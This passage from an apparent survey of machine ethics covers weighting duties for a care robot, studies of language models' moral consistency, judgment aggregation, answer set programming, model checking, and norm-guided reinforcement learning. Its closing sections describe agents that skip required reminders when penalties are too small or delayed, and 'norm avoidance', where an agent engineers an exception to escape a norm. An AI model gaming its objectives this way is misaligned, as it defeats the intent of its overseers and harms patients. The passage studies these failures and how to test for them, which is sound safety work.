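A designer can use this as a test by converting all the inputs, including weights and floors, to new units and running the program again. If a verdict changes, either someone has forgotten to convert a number or the method is faulty. A method that multiplies the weights of reasons on the same side fails this test. One reason of weight 6 beats two opposing reasons of weight 2 by 6 to 4, but loses by 60 to 400 if every weight is ten times as large.

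### Learning from judged cases

People are often surer about a case than about a weight. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson built on this in a series of systems for health care, which Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, describe and criticise. In one case, a patient refuses a drug that would make her slightly more comfortable, and the system has to decide whether to notify an overseer. The Andersons scored each option on three of W. D. Ross's prima facie duties:

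| Option | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| notify | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| do not notify | 0 | −1 | 2 |

They took "do not notify" to be correct, relying on the work of medical ethicists. Once they had scored and judged enough cases, they used inductive logic programming, which searches for general rules that fit a set of examples. This produced the rule that a care worker should challenge a patient's decision if it is not fully autonomous and either causes some harm or gives up a large benefit.

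Ethicists' verdicts on particular cases can also be used to set a weight. When the care robot notifies the nurse, it gains 2 points for doing good and loses 4 for autonomy, so the verdict "do not notify" implies that autonomy has more than half the weight of doing good. If the ethicists favoured notifying in another case, where it gained 4 points and lost 4, autonomy would have to weigh less than doing good. Together, the two verdicts would put autonomy's weight between 0.5 and 1 times that of doing good. If no weight fits all the verdicts as more are added, either the ethicists have contradicted themselves or the scores omit something that matters to them.

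Hooker and Kim object that the system learns from moral intuitions, which irrelevant details can influence, and they doubt that ethicists' intuitions are any better than other people's. The system also has nothing to learn from when the experts disagree. The Andersons replied that machines should not make choices in such cases, but waiting is also a choice for a robot.

Hooker and Kim also object to the scores. A company could calm the media and raise its share price by giving false testimony that sends an innocent manager to prison. If 10,000 shareholders each gain one point, the violation of her autonomy must score −10,001 to prevent this, but with a single shareholder −2 would be enough. This is a serious problem for adding up scores, but less of a problem for the rule that the system learned, which never lets a benefit override a fully autonomous decision. Hooker and Kim want to derive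 rules from consistency instead of using learned weights. Their main principle is that the reasons for an act must still make sense if everyone with the same reasons acts in the same way.

### Language models as judges

Later systems learned from far more judgments. Delphi, which Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) mention as a forerunner in *Incoherent by Design?*, was trained on 1.7 million moral judgments from crowd workers. General-purpose language models have learned from many more in ordinary text, and researchers now try to work out which values guide their answers. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) builds its list of values from dilemmas posted on Reddit instead of starting with a theorist's list. It then puts the dilemmas to GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini-2.5-Flash and infers each model's preferences from its choices.

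Such a study measures a model's preferences, which are not evidence of what a hospital should prefer. Choices also yield a weight only if each dilemma records how much of each value is at stake. If most of the lies were serious and most of the hurt feelings were slight, a model could choose honesty over kindness in 70 per cent of cases with almost any weighting of the two.

More basically, the choices must fit some ranking. If a model treats disloyalty as worse than unfairness, unfairness as worse than cruelty, and cruelty as worse than disloyalty, no set of weights can reproduce this cycle. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests whether models meet this requirement, using seven principles from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of what people moralise about. Each principle is an option in a choice task, represented by one-sentence descriptions of someone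 violating it. Only GPT-5.2 came close to a consistent ranking, and not with every set of descriptions. For comparison, tossing a coin for every pair would on average produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, or about 9 of the 35 possible with seven principles.

A model's verdict can also change with how someone tells the story. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen, 2026) reports on 129,156 judgments of everyday conflicts by GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. Superficial edits reversed 7.5 per cent of the verdicts, which is hardly more than noise, since the models' verdicts changed in 4 to 13 per cent of cases when the same question was repeated. Telling the same story from another person's point of view reversed 24.3 per cent. For the care robot, this could mean that the weight a model gives confidentiality depends on whether the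 patient or the nurse describes the case.

The reversals were concentrated in morally ambiguous cases. A designer needs these cases, because locating a weight precisely requires cases in which the options are nearly equal. Everyone agrees that the robot may tell the nurse in order to save a life, so asking about that reveals almost nothing about k.

Nokhiz and colleagues report contradiction rates of up to 78 per cent. They gave three small models (GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2) 36 prompts, with three versions for each combination of four scenarios and three ethical theories. Gemini-based agents and human annotators translated the answers into modal logic with an operator for obligation, and the researchers looked for conflicts between answers to the three versions. The 78 per cent figure comes from seven of nine pairs of answers in one scenario, about lying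 to a dying mother with dementia. Across all four scenarios, 9 of 36 pairs conflicted when the prompts appealed to duties and 7 of 36 when they appealed to consequences.

Even the seven pairs may overstate the problem. In one version of the prompt, lying breaks a duty of truthfulness, and in another, telling the truth breaks a duty to protect the mother. Both versions end with the question of whether "this" is morally correct, and a consistent person could answer them differently. In the paper's worked example, Llama's first response makes the answer depend on motives and consequences, and its second on weighing honesty against harm. The paper counts these responses as conflicting, though both can be true.

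Newer models than the ones tested may give more consistent verdicts. Until someone shows that they do, a hospital could sensibly use a model to write test cases and find conflicting rules, and leave the verdicts to people. If it does use a model's verdicts, it should ask the model about each case several times and from the point of view of each person involved, and discard the verdicts that change.

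### Several judges

More than one person will usually supply the judgments. Judgment aggregation is the study of how a group can combine its members' judgments on logically connected questions. *Fuzzy Logic Based Judgment Aggregation* (Uhl 2023) introduces the field's central problem with an example involving three judges. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if the contract was valid and he breached it.

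| | Valid contract | Breach | Liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority's views are inconsistent even though each judge's are consistent. The court can vote only on the premises and find him liable, or vote only on the conclusion and find him not liable.

Replacing majority voting with another rule does not solve the problem in general. Dietrich and List (2007), in *Judgment aggregation with consistency alone*, prove that if the questions are even mildly connected, any rule that treats "yes" and "no" alike and always gives consistent results is dictatorial, meaning that it always adopts the judgment of one particular member. Putting "ought" in front of every question may not help either. Nagai and Ono (2026), in *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments*, allow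 only questions that contain a modal operator, such as □p, □□p and □□□p, and still find that certain ring-shaped arrangements of worlds force a dictatorship. One can read □ as "ought" here because every world has access to some world, as SDL requires. However, a hospital will rarely ask its staff about nested obligations such as □□p, and the theorem covers only yes-or-no answers.

When judgments come in degrees, the obvious rule is to average them. The three judges' averages are 2/3 for a valid contract, 2/3 for a breach and 1/3 for liability. If "and" takes the smaller value, liability should be 2/3 rather than 1/3, so the averages are still inconsistent. With Łukasiewicz's conjunction, liability should be 2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3, which matches the average. This conjunction does not always remove the inconsistency, but the example shows that whether a group contradicts itself can depend on the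 logic.

Uhl presents a condition, due to Fermüller, under which averaging works when "and" takes the smaller value and "or" the larger. Everyone must rank the basic claims in the same order, and "not" may appear only in front of a whole formula. If every judge is at least as sure of the breach as of the contract, "valid and breached" has the same value as "valid" for each of them, so the two averages are also equal. The three judges don't meet the condition because Judge 2 doubts only the breach and Judge 3 doubts only the contract.

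Fermüller and Uhl (2025), in *Some Consistency Results for Many-Valued Judgment Aggregation*, extend these results. They show how averaging can also produce consistent judgments in Łukasiewicz logic, for certain sets of questions, and they cover further rules for Gödel logic. They also prove that taking the *median*, the middle answer, produces consistent judgments in any many-valued logic if the judges can be lined up so that the answers to each question only rise or only fall along the line. The judge in the middle then has the median answer to every question, so the group adopts that judge's consistent view.

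Other results about many-valued judgments are mostly negative, but Fermüller (2023), in *Judgment Aggregation with Graded Deontic Logics*, claimed that consistency is much easier to achieve if people rate how far something *should* be the case. The following year, Fermüller claimed only that there are more options. He based both versions on Dellunde and Godo's work, and their two logics suggest when the claim will hold. Suppose two nurses rate the norms of the care robot:

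| | Remind her | Do not tell the nurse | Both norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day nurse | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Night nurse | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

In NSDL, the degree of "both norms" must be the smaller of the two norms' degrees, so the average should be 0.6 and the group is inconsistent. PSDL treats degrees as probabilities and allows anything from 0.2 to 0.6. Averages of probabilities always obey the laws of probability, so averaging can never make a group inconsistent in PSDL. But these probabilities measure doubt about the norms, not their importance. The preliminary results that Fermüller announced in 2025 also include impossibility results.

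A designer can avoid much of this by combining the inputs. If the staff agree on a single set of outcome values or a single k, and the program derives all the duties from that, the duties are consistent for the same reason that one person's are. But most of the group may reject the result, as can happen when the court votes only on the premises.

### Mean or median

Suppose three stakeholders answer the question about the 100 patients with 10, about 13 and 30. Their values of k are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. The mean is 0.533, which gives w1 a value of 6 + 4 × 0.533 = 8.13 and w2 a value of 8. The robot therefore keeps quiet, even though two of the three stakeholders think it should tell the nurse.

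One can defend the mean by saying that the third stakeholder cares more. On her figures, choosing w2 would lose 1.6 points, whereas choosing w1 would lose 0.8 points on the first stakeholder's figures and 0.4 on the second's. This assumes that a point of health means the same to all three. It also ignores the fact that they could have expressed the same opinions differently:

| How they write the weight | Answers | Mean | Equivalent k | Choice |
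|---|---|---|---|---|
| confidentiality relative to health | 0.3, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.53 | w1 |
| health relative to confidentiality | 3.33, 2.5, 1.11 | 2.31 | 0.43 | w2 |
| confidentiality as a share of the total weight | 23%, 29%, 47% | 33% | 0.49 | w2 |

Whether the nurse learns the secret should not depend on the layout of a questionnaire. The median avoids this problem because the second stakeholder is in the middle however the stakeholders write the weights. The median gives k = 0.4 and selects w2. It is also harder to manipulate. The first stakeholder could reverse the mean's result by claiming that k is 0, but the median would stay at 0.4.

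The median also fits the result of Fermüller and Uhl. As k rises, the order of any two outcomes in the table changes at most once, so any disagreement over a pair is between stakeholders with lower values of k and those with higher values. Majority voting on each pair therefore gives a consistent ranking, which is the second stakeholder's. With three or more values to weigh, disagreements need not divide this way, and majority voting may not give a consistent ranking. Researchers are still comparing the two methods. *Comparing Methods for Distance-based Many-valued Judgment Aggregation* (Thölke and Fermüller, 2026) compares them under several ways of measuring the distance between judgments, and *Numerical Judgment Aggregation* (Smits, 2025) develops a general framework for combining numerical judgments.

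Neither method determines who should have a say. If the third stakeholder is the patient, the secret is hers, and treating her as one voice among three already puts her at a considerable disadvantage.

### Reporting a range

Once it has a weight, the hospital should find out how far it could be wrong without changing what the robot does. For the care robot this takes a few lines of arithmetic:

| Situation | Choice at k = 0.53 | Range of k in which it stands | Stakeholders in the range |
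|---|---|---|---|
| everything works | w1 | above 0.5 | one of three |
| the loudspeaker has failed | w3, not w4 | below 2.25 | all three |
| the nurse will be told anyway | w2, not w3 | every k | all three |

The stakeholders need another meeting only for the situation in the top row. They can approve what the robot does in the other two situations even if they still disagree about k.

The check should include the other inputs too. At k = 0.53, the robot keeps quiet if telling the nurse would help fewer than 17.8 patients in 100. The estimate is 16.7, but a trial with 100 patients could easily be off by 3 or 4. So even if all three stakeholders sincerely agreed on 0.53, the hospital would not know whether the robot ought to tell the nurse.

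Nobody knows that confidentiality has 0.53 times the weight of health, and writing it down makes a rough compromise look like a measurement. Some critics will reject the whole exercise for this reason. Staff who see "8.13 against 8" may trust a difference that the evidence can't support, so the program should display the range instead. But leaving out the number does not remove the judgment, because a robot in this situation still either tells the nurse or keeps quiet, and whoever programmed it to keep quiet has acted as if k were above 0.5.

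## Computing and testing the obligations of an artificial agent

Once the hospital has chosen its norms and weights, a program has to find the best outcome still available. Engineers also need to check that the norms have the consequences the hospital intended.

### A program for the care robot

In answer set programming (ASP), you describe what a solution must look like and leave the search to a solver. The solver returns *answer sets*, which are sets of facts that fit the description. The care robot's norms take five lines:

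```
r v -r.
t v -t.
:~ -r.      [5:1]
:~ r, t.    [2:1]
:~ -r, -t.  [5:1]
```

The first two lines encode the robot's choices. It reminds the patient (r) or does not (-r), and it tells the nurse (t) or does not (-t), which makes four answer sets, w1 to w4. The other three lines are *weak constraints*. Each describes a way of breaking a norm and penalizes any answer set that matches. The first number in the brackets is the weight and the second is the priority level. As in penalty logic, the solver adds up the weights. The totals are 0 for w1, 2 for w2, 5 for w3 and 10 for w4, so it returns w1.

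If the loudspeaker has failed, we add the fact `-r.` to the program and leave the three norms unchanged. This removes w1 and w2, and the solver returns w3, which has a penalty of 5, compared with 10 for w4.

The same program can calculate SDLD's degrees. The best outcome without a reminder has a penalty of 5, the best overall has a penalty of 0 and the worst has a penalty of 10, so the duty to remind her again has degree (5 − 0)/(10 − 0) = 0.5.

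Levels produce lexical priority, with the highest level first. If the hospital moves the confidentiality norm, the fourth line, to level 2, w2 becomes the only outcome with a penalty at that level and drops to last place, behind w4. If the nurse will find out anyway, the robot will then choose w3 over w2 and leave the patient without a reminder.

### The paradoxes in answer set programming

The five-line program picks an outcome but does not list the robot's duties. A fuller method in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) does. For every action, the program guesses whether it is obligatory, whether it is forbidden and whether the agent does it. It rejects any guess in which an action is both obligatory and forbidden, or in which the agent fails to do something obligatory. A norm such as "mail the letter" becomes a penalty on answer sets in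 which mailing is not obligatory. A small penalty at the lowest level on every obligation and prohibition keeps the program from adding ones that no norm calls for.

Hatschka and colleagues tried this on several puzzles:

- **Ross's letter.** No optimal answer set makes burning the letter obligatory. In one of the two, however, the agent mails the letter and also burns it, until someone adds a rule that it cannot do both.
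- **Plato's dilemma.** The duty to help the child is at level 3 and the dinner appointment at level 2. The only optimal answer set contains the duty to help.
- **The fence.** A cottage ought to have no fence, any fence ought to be white, and a cottage by the sea may have a fence. The program correctly drops the duty to have a white fence when the cottage is by the sea.

These results are good, but partly because the program can express so little. It assigns obligations only to listed actions, and "mail it or burn it" is not listed, so the program never derives Ross's unwanted duty. Axiom K also holds only in a weakened form, because a conflicting duty of equal or higher importance can block the conclusion.

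Because the program rejects unfulfilled obligations, a care robot that has failed to remind the patient no longer has a duty to remind her. The program records the failure only as a penalty of 5, which is not enough for a robot that is supposed to apologise.

Hatschka and colleagues recommend using levels for most priorities, and weights when several lesser duties can together match a greater one. They acknowledge that complicated norms lead to large programs. They also find it awkward to encode duties to maintain a condition, such as keeping a child dry, because many different events could make the child wet.

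Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, treat norms as hard constraints, which every answer set must satisfy, rather than weighting them. They claim that this resolves the paradoxes too. But if the hospital added the fact `-r` to a program with "remind her" as a hard constraint, there would be no answer set. Someone would first have to switch the norm off, which is possible because Gupta and colleagues let a program include or exclude norms selectively. With weak constraints, the designer doesn't have to anticipate every such case.

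### Checking a logic with a theorem prover

A solver applies the norms it is given, but logicians can also find out what a deontic logic allows in general by translating it into higher-order logic, which can express statements about properties and relations as well as individual things. This translation, called an *embedding*, treats possible worlds as objects and sentences as properties that worlds can have. O(p|q) then abbreviates "all the best q-worlds are p-worlds". Existing tools for higher-order logic also work for the embedded deontic logic, so logicians don't have to write a new prover.

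In *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, Parent and Benzmüller (2023) use the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to embed system E, the weakest of the preference-based systems in Parent's table, and its extensions in higher-order logic. Isabelle's Sledgehammer tool passes a claim to automatic provers, and its Nitpick tool looks for a small model in which the claim is false. The embedding of E is faithful, meaning that a formula is valid in E exactly when its translation is valid in higher-order logic. One prover took one millisecond to prove one of E's axioms and ten milliseconds to prove another.

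An engineer could enter the care robot's three norms and the fact that the robot has not reminded the patient. Sledgehammer should be able to derive a contradiction from these in an embedding of SDL. In system E, the ranking w1, w2, w3, w4 is a model of the same norms, and it is small enough that Nitpick could find a similar one.

Parent and Benzmüller also checked how the requirements on a ranking relate to the axioms. Whenever they assumed the matching requirement, Sledgehammer proved the axiom. When they dropped it, Nitpick found counterexamples, typically with three worlds or fewer. But an axiom can be true in a model whose ranking lacks the requirement, so a hospital whose data satisfy rational monotony can't conclude that its ranking is transitive.

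When Nitpick finds no model, the assumptions may still be consistent, because it searches for finite models and some consistent assumptions have only infinite ones. Parent and Benzmüller found such a case in Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion", a puzzle about whether a huge population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller, happier one. If "best" means maximal, assuming that "better than" is transitive leads to a contradiction only when there are finitely many worlds.

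*Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (Lawniczak, 2025) encodes passages of the EU's law on artificial intelligence. SDL was sufficient for the article on prohibited systems. The contrary-to-duty obligations, such as a provider's duty to correct a system that breaks the rules, required Carmo and Jones's logic, which *Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL* (2018) had already embedded. Both tools handled these passages. But Lawniczak had a similar problem when embedding a logic of time, agency and obligation. Nitpick could not find any model, presumably because all the logic's models are infinite.

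A proof also shows only that a conclusion follows from the axioms. Given Carmo and Jones's conditions 5(b), 5(e) and 5(f), a prover would confirm that James ought to get a C once an A is out of reach, but a person would have to notice that a B would be better.

These embeddings use rankings rather than numerical degrees. Lawniczak suggests using fuzzy logic for phrases in the Act such as "to the extent to which", but did not include it in the experiments. SDLD should be much easier to add, since each of its levels is an ordinary accessibility relation and higher-order logic can express the condition that the relations are nested.

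### Checking the obligations of a car

Model checking starts from a model of one particular machine. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, built a checker for Horty's logic of agency. The machine is a network of states connected by actions, with a weight on each connection. The checker takes three steps:

1. For each action available now, calculate the best and worst total value that could follow.
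2. Discard an action if even its best result is worse than the worst result of another.
3. Check whether every remaining action guarantees the result in question. If so, the machine ought to bring it about.

Suppose the care robot can't tell whether its loudspeaker works. Telling the nurse yields 5 to 8 points, and staying silent yields 0 to 10. The ranges overlap, so the checker discards neither action and the robot has no duty to do either. A robot with complete control over both acts would have four options, and only w1 would remain.

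Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tested a published controller for driving on and off a motorway. They expected the car to have no duty to avoid collisions forever, because another driver can always hit it, and the checker confirmed this. More surprisingly, the car still lacked this duty under the condition that no collision ever happens, since its own actions don't guarantee a safe journey. A hospital would have the same difficulty with the norm "make sure she takes her pill", because the patient can refuse.

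In a modified version of the model, a collision requires both cars to drive aggressively. With one set of weights, the car ought to avoid a collision in the next step. With another, it has no such obligation and may deliberately drive aggressively. The road, the cars and the possible actions are the same in both cases. Someone reading only the weights could easily miss this difference, which is a strong argument for checking the obligations that the weights produce.

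Shea-Blymyer and Abbas used the same logic to formalise some of the rules in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, Intel's proposal for how self-driving cars should behave in traffic. They found a gap in these rules, which imply that a car is permitted to help cause an accident between others.

### Learning with norms

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards and gradually learns a *policy*, a rule for what to do in each state. The usual aim is to maximise the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Designers can add norms to this framework in several ways.

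The simplest method is to subtract a penalty from the agent's reward for each violation, or to add a reward for each norm it obeys. Such feedback can make learning much easier. In *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)* (2019), a simulated shopper had to learn norms such as leaving through the door after paying. Ordinary learning had failed in 4 million episodes without feedback on individual norms, but performance improved steadily with that feedback, even though the experimenters had added another norm. However, they divided one point equally among the norms, so adding a fourth, however minor, would lower the value of even the most important norm from a third of a point to a quarter.

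*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) uses one reward function for the task and a separate one to punish norm violations. Alcaraz (2026) builds on this idea in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*. Stakeholders such as the user, the manufacturer and the law contribute arguments about whether a norm applies in the current situation. The agent learns separate values for violations and rewards, and prioritizes avoiding violations. Alcaraz tested the design in simulated taxi environments.

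A third approach makes the norm a constraint. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) illustrates it with a home-care robot that earns more reward the faster it gives a medicine reminder, helps with the shower and makes breakfast. The fastest order may be wrong, because people expect breakfast after the shower and medicine after breakfast, except on fasting days. The paper's algorithm searches for the policy with the highest reward among those that satisfy the norm.

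A norm in this system can include a probability, as in "with probability at least 0.95, she takes her pill", so it can require something that the robot cannot guarantee. The algorithm finds only a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, so a very different policy might be better. Makarova and Abbas tested the algorithm on small sample problems. In a related paper, *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024) check whether a trained agent has the right obligations and modify its policy if it does not. Their tests used toy gridworlds and simplified models of neural policies.

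### Supervisors

A designer can add a supervisor that checks each action before the agent performs it, instead of changing how the agent learns. Hatschka and colleagues tested such a supervisor on the video game Pac-Man, in which the player eats pellets in a maze while avoiding two ghosts. After eating a large pellet, the player can eat the ghosts for extra points. The "vegan" rules forbid eating either ghost, while the "vegetarian" rules forbid it only for the blue ghost. The "weak vegan" rules also forbid eating the orange ghost until the player has eaten a ghost, and they require the player to pause for one move after eating one.

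The agent trained on 250 games and played 1,000 test games. Hatschka and colleagues compared their supervisor with an earlier one that uses defeasible deontic logic:

| Rules | Supervisor | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vegan | defeasible logic | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.023 | 0.020 | 10.1 s |
| vegan | weak constraints | 91.2% | 1,217 | 0.013 | 0.018 | 6.7 s |
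| vegetarian | defeasible logic | 94.0% | 1,414 | 0.010 | 0.790 | 9.8 s |
| vegetarian | weak constraints | 90.6% | 1,366 | 0.001 | 0.788 | 6.5 s |
| weak vegan | weak constraints | 89.9% | 1,204 | 0.002 | 0.043 | 6.7 s |

Under the vegan rules, the number of ghosts eaten in 1,000 games fell from 43 to 31, which could be due to chance. The agent won a smaller share of games under the vegetarian rules, and that drop is probably not due to chance. Hatschka and colleagues attribute it to the agent's preference for losing over eating the ghost.

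Some violations remained because the supervisor looks only at the next move. If Pac-Man is already trapped between two edible ghosts, every move breaks a rule, and the supervisor can only pick the least bad one. An agent that receives penalties during training can learn to stay out of such traps, so the two methods work well together.

Supervisors can also partly correct an action. *Mechanical Conscience* (Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues, 2026) proposes a filter that minimises the squared change to the agent's action plus a weighted sum of violations. Suppose a robot on a hospital ward is about to speak at 80 decibels at night, when the limit is 50, and each decibel over the limit adds a penalty of 20. For corrected volumes u of at least 50, the filter minimises (u − 80)² + 20(u − 50). The minimum is at u = 70, which is still loud enough to wake patients. The filter enforces the limit in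 this case only if the penalty per decibel is at least 60.

### How hard the calculations are

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input. In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) finds that most problems posed by the main ethical theories are intractable, and concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible.

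When norms concern yes-or-no facts, a single outcome is easy to check by adding up the penalties for the norms it breaks. Determining whether at least one outcome breaks none of them is much harder. This is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete, and most computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm solves every case of it.

Weights turn this yes-or-no question into a search for the lowest total penalty, but they add little computation. The care robot's three penalties add up to 12, so a program could first check whether any outcome has a total penalty of 6 or less, then keep halving the remaining range. Four such checks are enough, and doubling all the weights adds only one more. Calculating an SDLD degree takes three searches, one each for the best outcome, the worst outcome, and the best outcome in which the duty is not fulfilled.

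Combining many decisions is a bigger problem. If a robot has four options for each of 30 patients, there are 4³⁰ combinations, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need more than 36 years. But if nothing the robot does for one patient affects another, it can solve 30 small problems instead. Stenseke's result is about finding the best solution in the worst case, and it gives designers a good reason to keep decisions separate when possible and otherwise to accept a plan that is good but may not be the best.

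The running time of Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's model checker is roughly proportional to the size of the machine's model but can double with each symbol in the obligation. Grading also requires calculating the best and worst values for each action. Conditional obligations are harder to check. If each state has up to four successors, a condition covering ten steps can multiply the work by 4¹⁰, or about a million.

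### What to test for

A penalty can be too small to deter an agent from breaking a norm. Suppose a care robot earns 10 points for speed if it always gives reminders and 16 if it skips one when it is busy. A penalty of 5 makes skipping the better policy, by 11 to 10. In an earlier Pac-Man design that Hatschka and colleagues describe, the agent ate around two ghosts per game when its designers gave the norms little importance. When a penalty is too small, violations continue after training, mostly where breaking the norm earns the most reward.

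Raising the penalty to 10 solves the problem only while everything else stays the same:

| Situation | Always remind | Skip when busy |
|---|---|---|
| penalty of 5 | 10 | 16 − 5 = 11 |
| penalty of 10 | 10 | 16 − 10 = 6 |
| penalty of 10, reward for speed doubled | 20 | 32 − 10 = 22 |
| penalty of 10, but ten steps later | 10 | 16 − 3.5 = 12.5 |

In the third row, a manager who wants faster rounds has unknowingly made it worthwhile for the agent to skip reminders. A tester can find this by multiplying the task reward by 2, 5 and 10 and checking whether violations rise. In the last row, each step of delay reduces the value of a reward or penalty by 10 per cent, so a penalty of 10 that arrives ten steps later counts for only 10 × 0.9¹⁰ = 3.5. Here the violations cluster among norms whose breach is discovered late, such as a norm about a record that nobody reads until the evening. Keeping violations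 separate from rewards and giving them priority prevents the failure in the third row, but a delayed violation can still count for less than an earlier, smaller one.

A missing norm produces ties. If the robot gets an arm and the program gains the choice "knock the patient over or not", but no norm against it, the solver finds two versions of w1 with a penalty of 0, and in one of them the patient ends up on the floor. Many solvers stop at the first optimal answer set, so a tester should request all of them and show them to a nurse. If the nurse thinks one of these answer sets is clearly worse than another, the list lacks a norm.

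Alcaraz identifies a subtler failure called *norm avoidance*, in which an agent learns to get around a norm instead of obeying it. Suppose the robot has to remind the patient unless she is asleep. It could wait until she falls asleep and then move on. Giving norms priority over rewards doesn't help, because the robot violates no norm. The tester should count how often each exception applies and whether the robot brought it about. If violations and pills taken both fall during training while exceptions apply more often, the robot is probably avoiding the norm.

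The tester should also vary each penalty, as with k. When the nurse will find out anyway, the robot reminds the patient as long as the penalty for breaking confidentiality is below 5. The hospital set it at 2, well below that limit. The decision not to skip reminders is less secure, because it changes when the penalty for skipping falls below 6, or at a higher penalty if someone raises the reward for speed.

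### From simulation to the ward

The Pac-Man, taxi and gridworld agents existed only in software, and Shea-Blymyer and Abbas checked a model of a motorway controller rather than a car on a road. The rulebooks of Censi and colleagues came closer to everyday use, since nuTonomy used the format on its cars. But a rulebook ranks a car's options without deriving obligations from axioms, so its use on those cars is weak evidence of how a deontic logic would perform.

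A simulation can also supply facts that a physical robot has to work out. In the designs that Alcaraz builds on, every state comes with labels that the program uses to detect violations. A robot on a ward needs a microphone to tell whether its loudspeaker worked and perhaps a camera to tell whether the patient was awake. If it wrongly records that it has reminded her, it will stay silent and bring about w4, while its log shows w1 and a cost of 0. Testers should therefore feed the program false labels and compare its log with what happened to the patient. By the earlier calculation, silence is better only if the label "reminded" is correct more than five times in seven.
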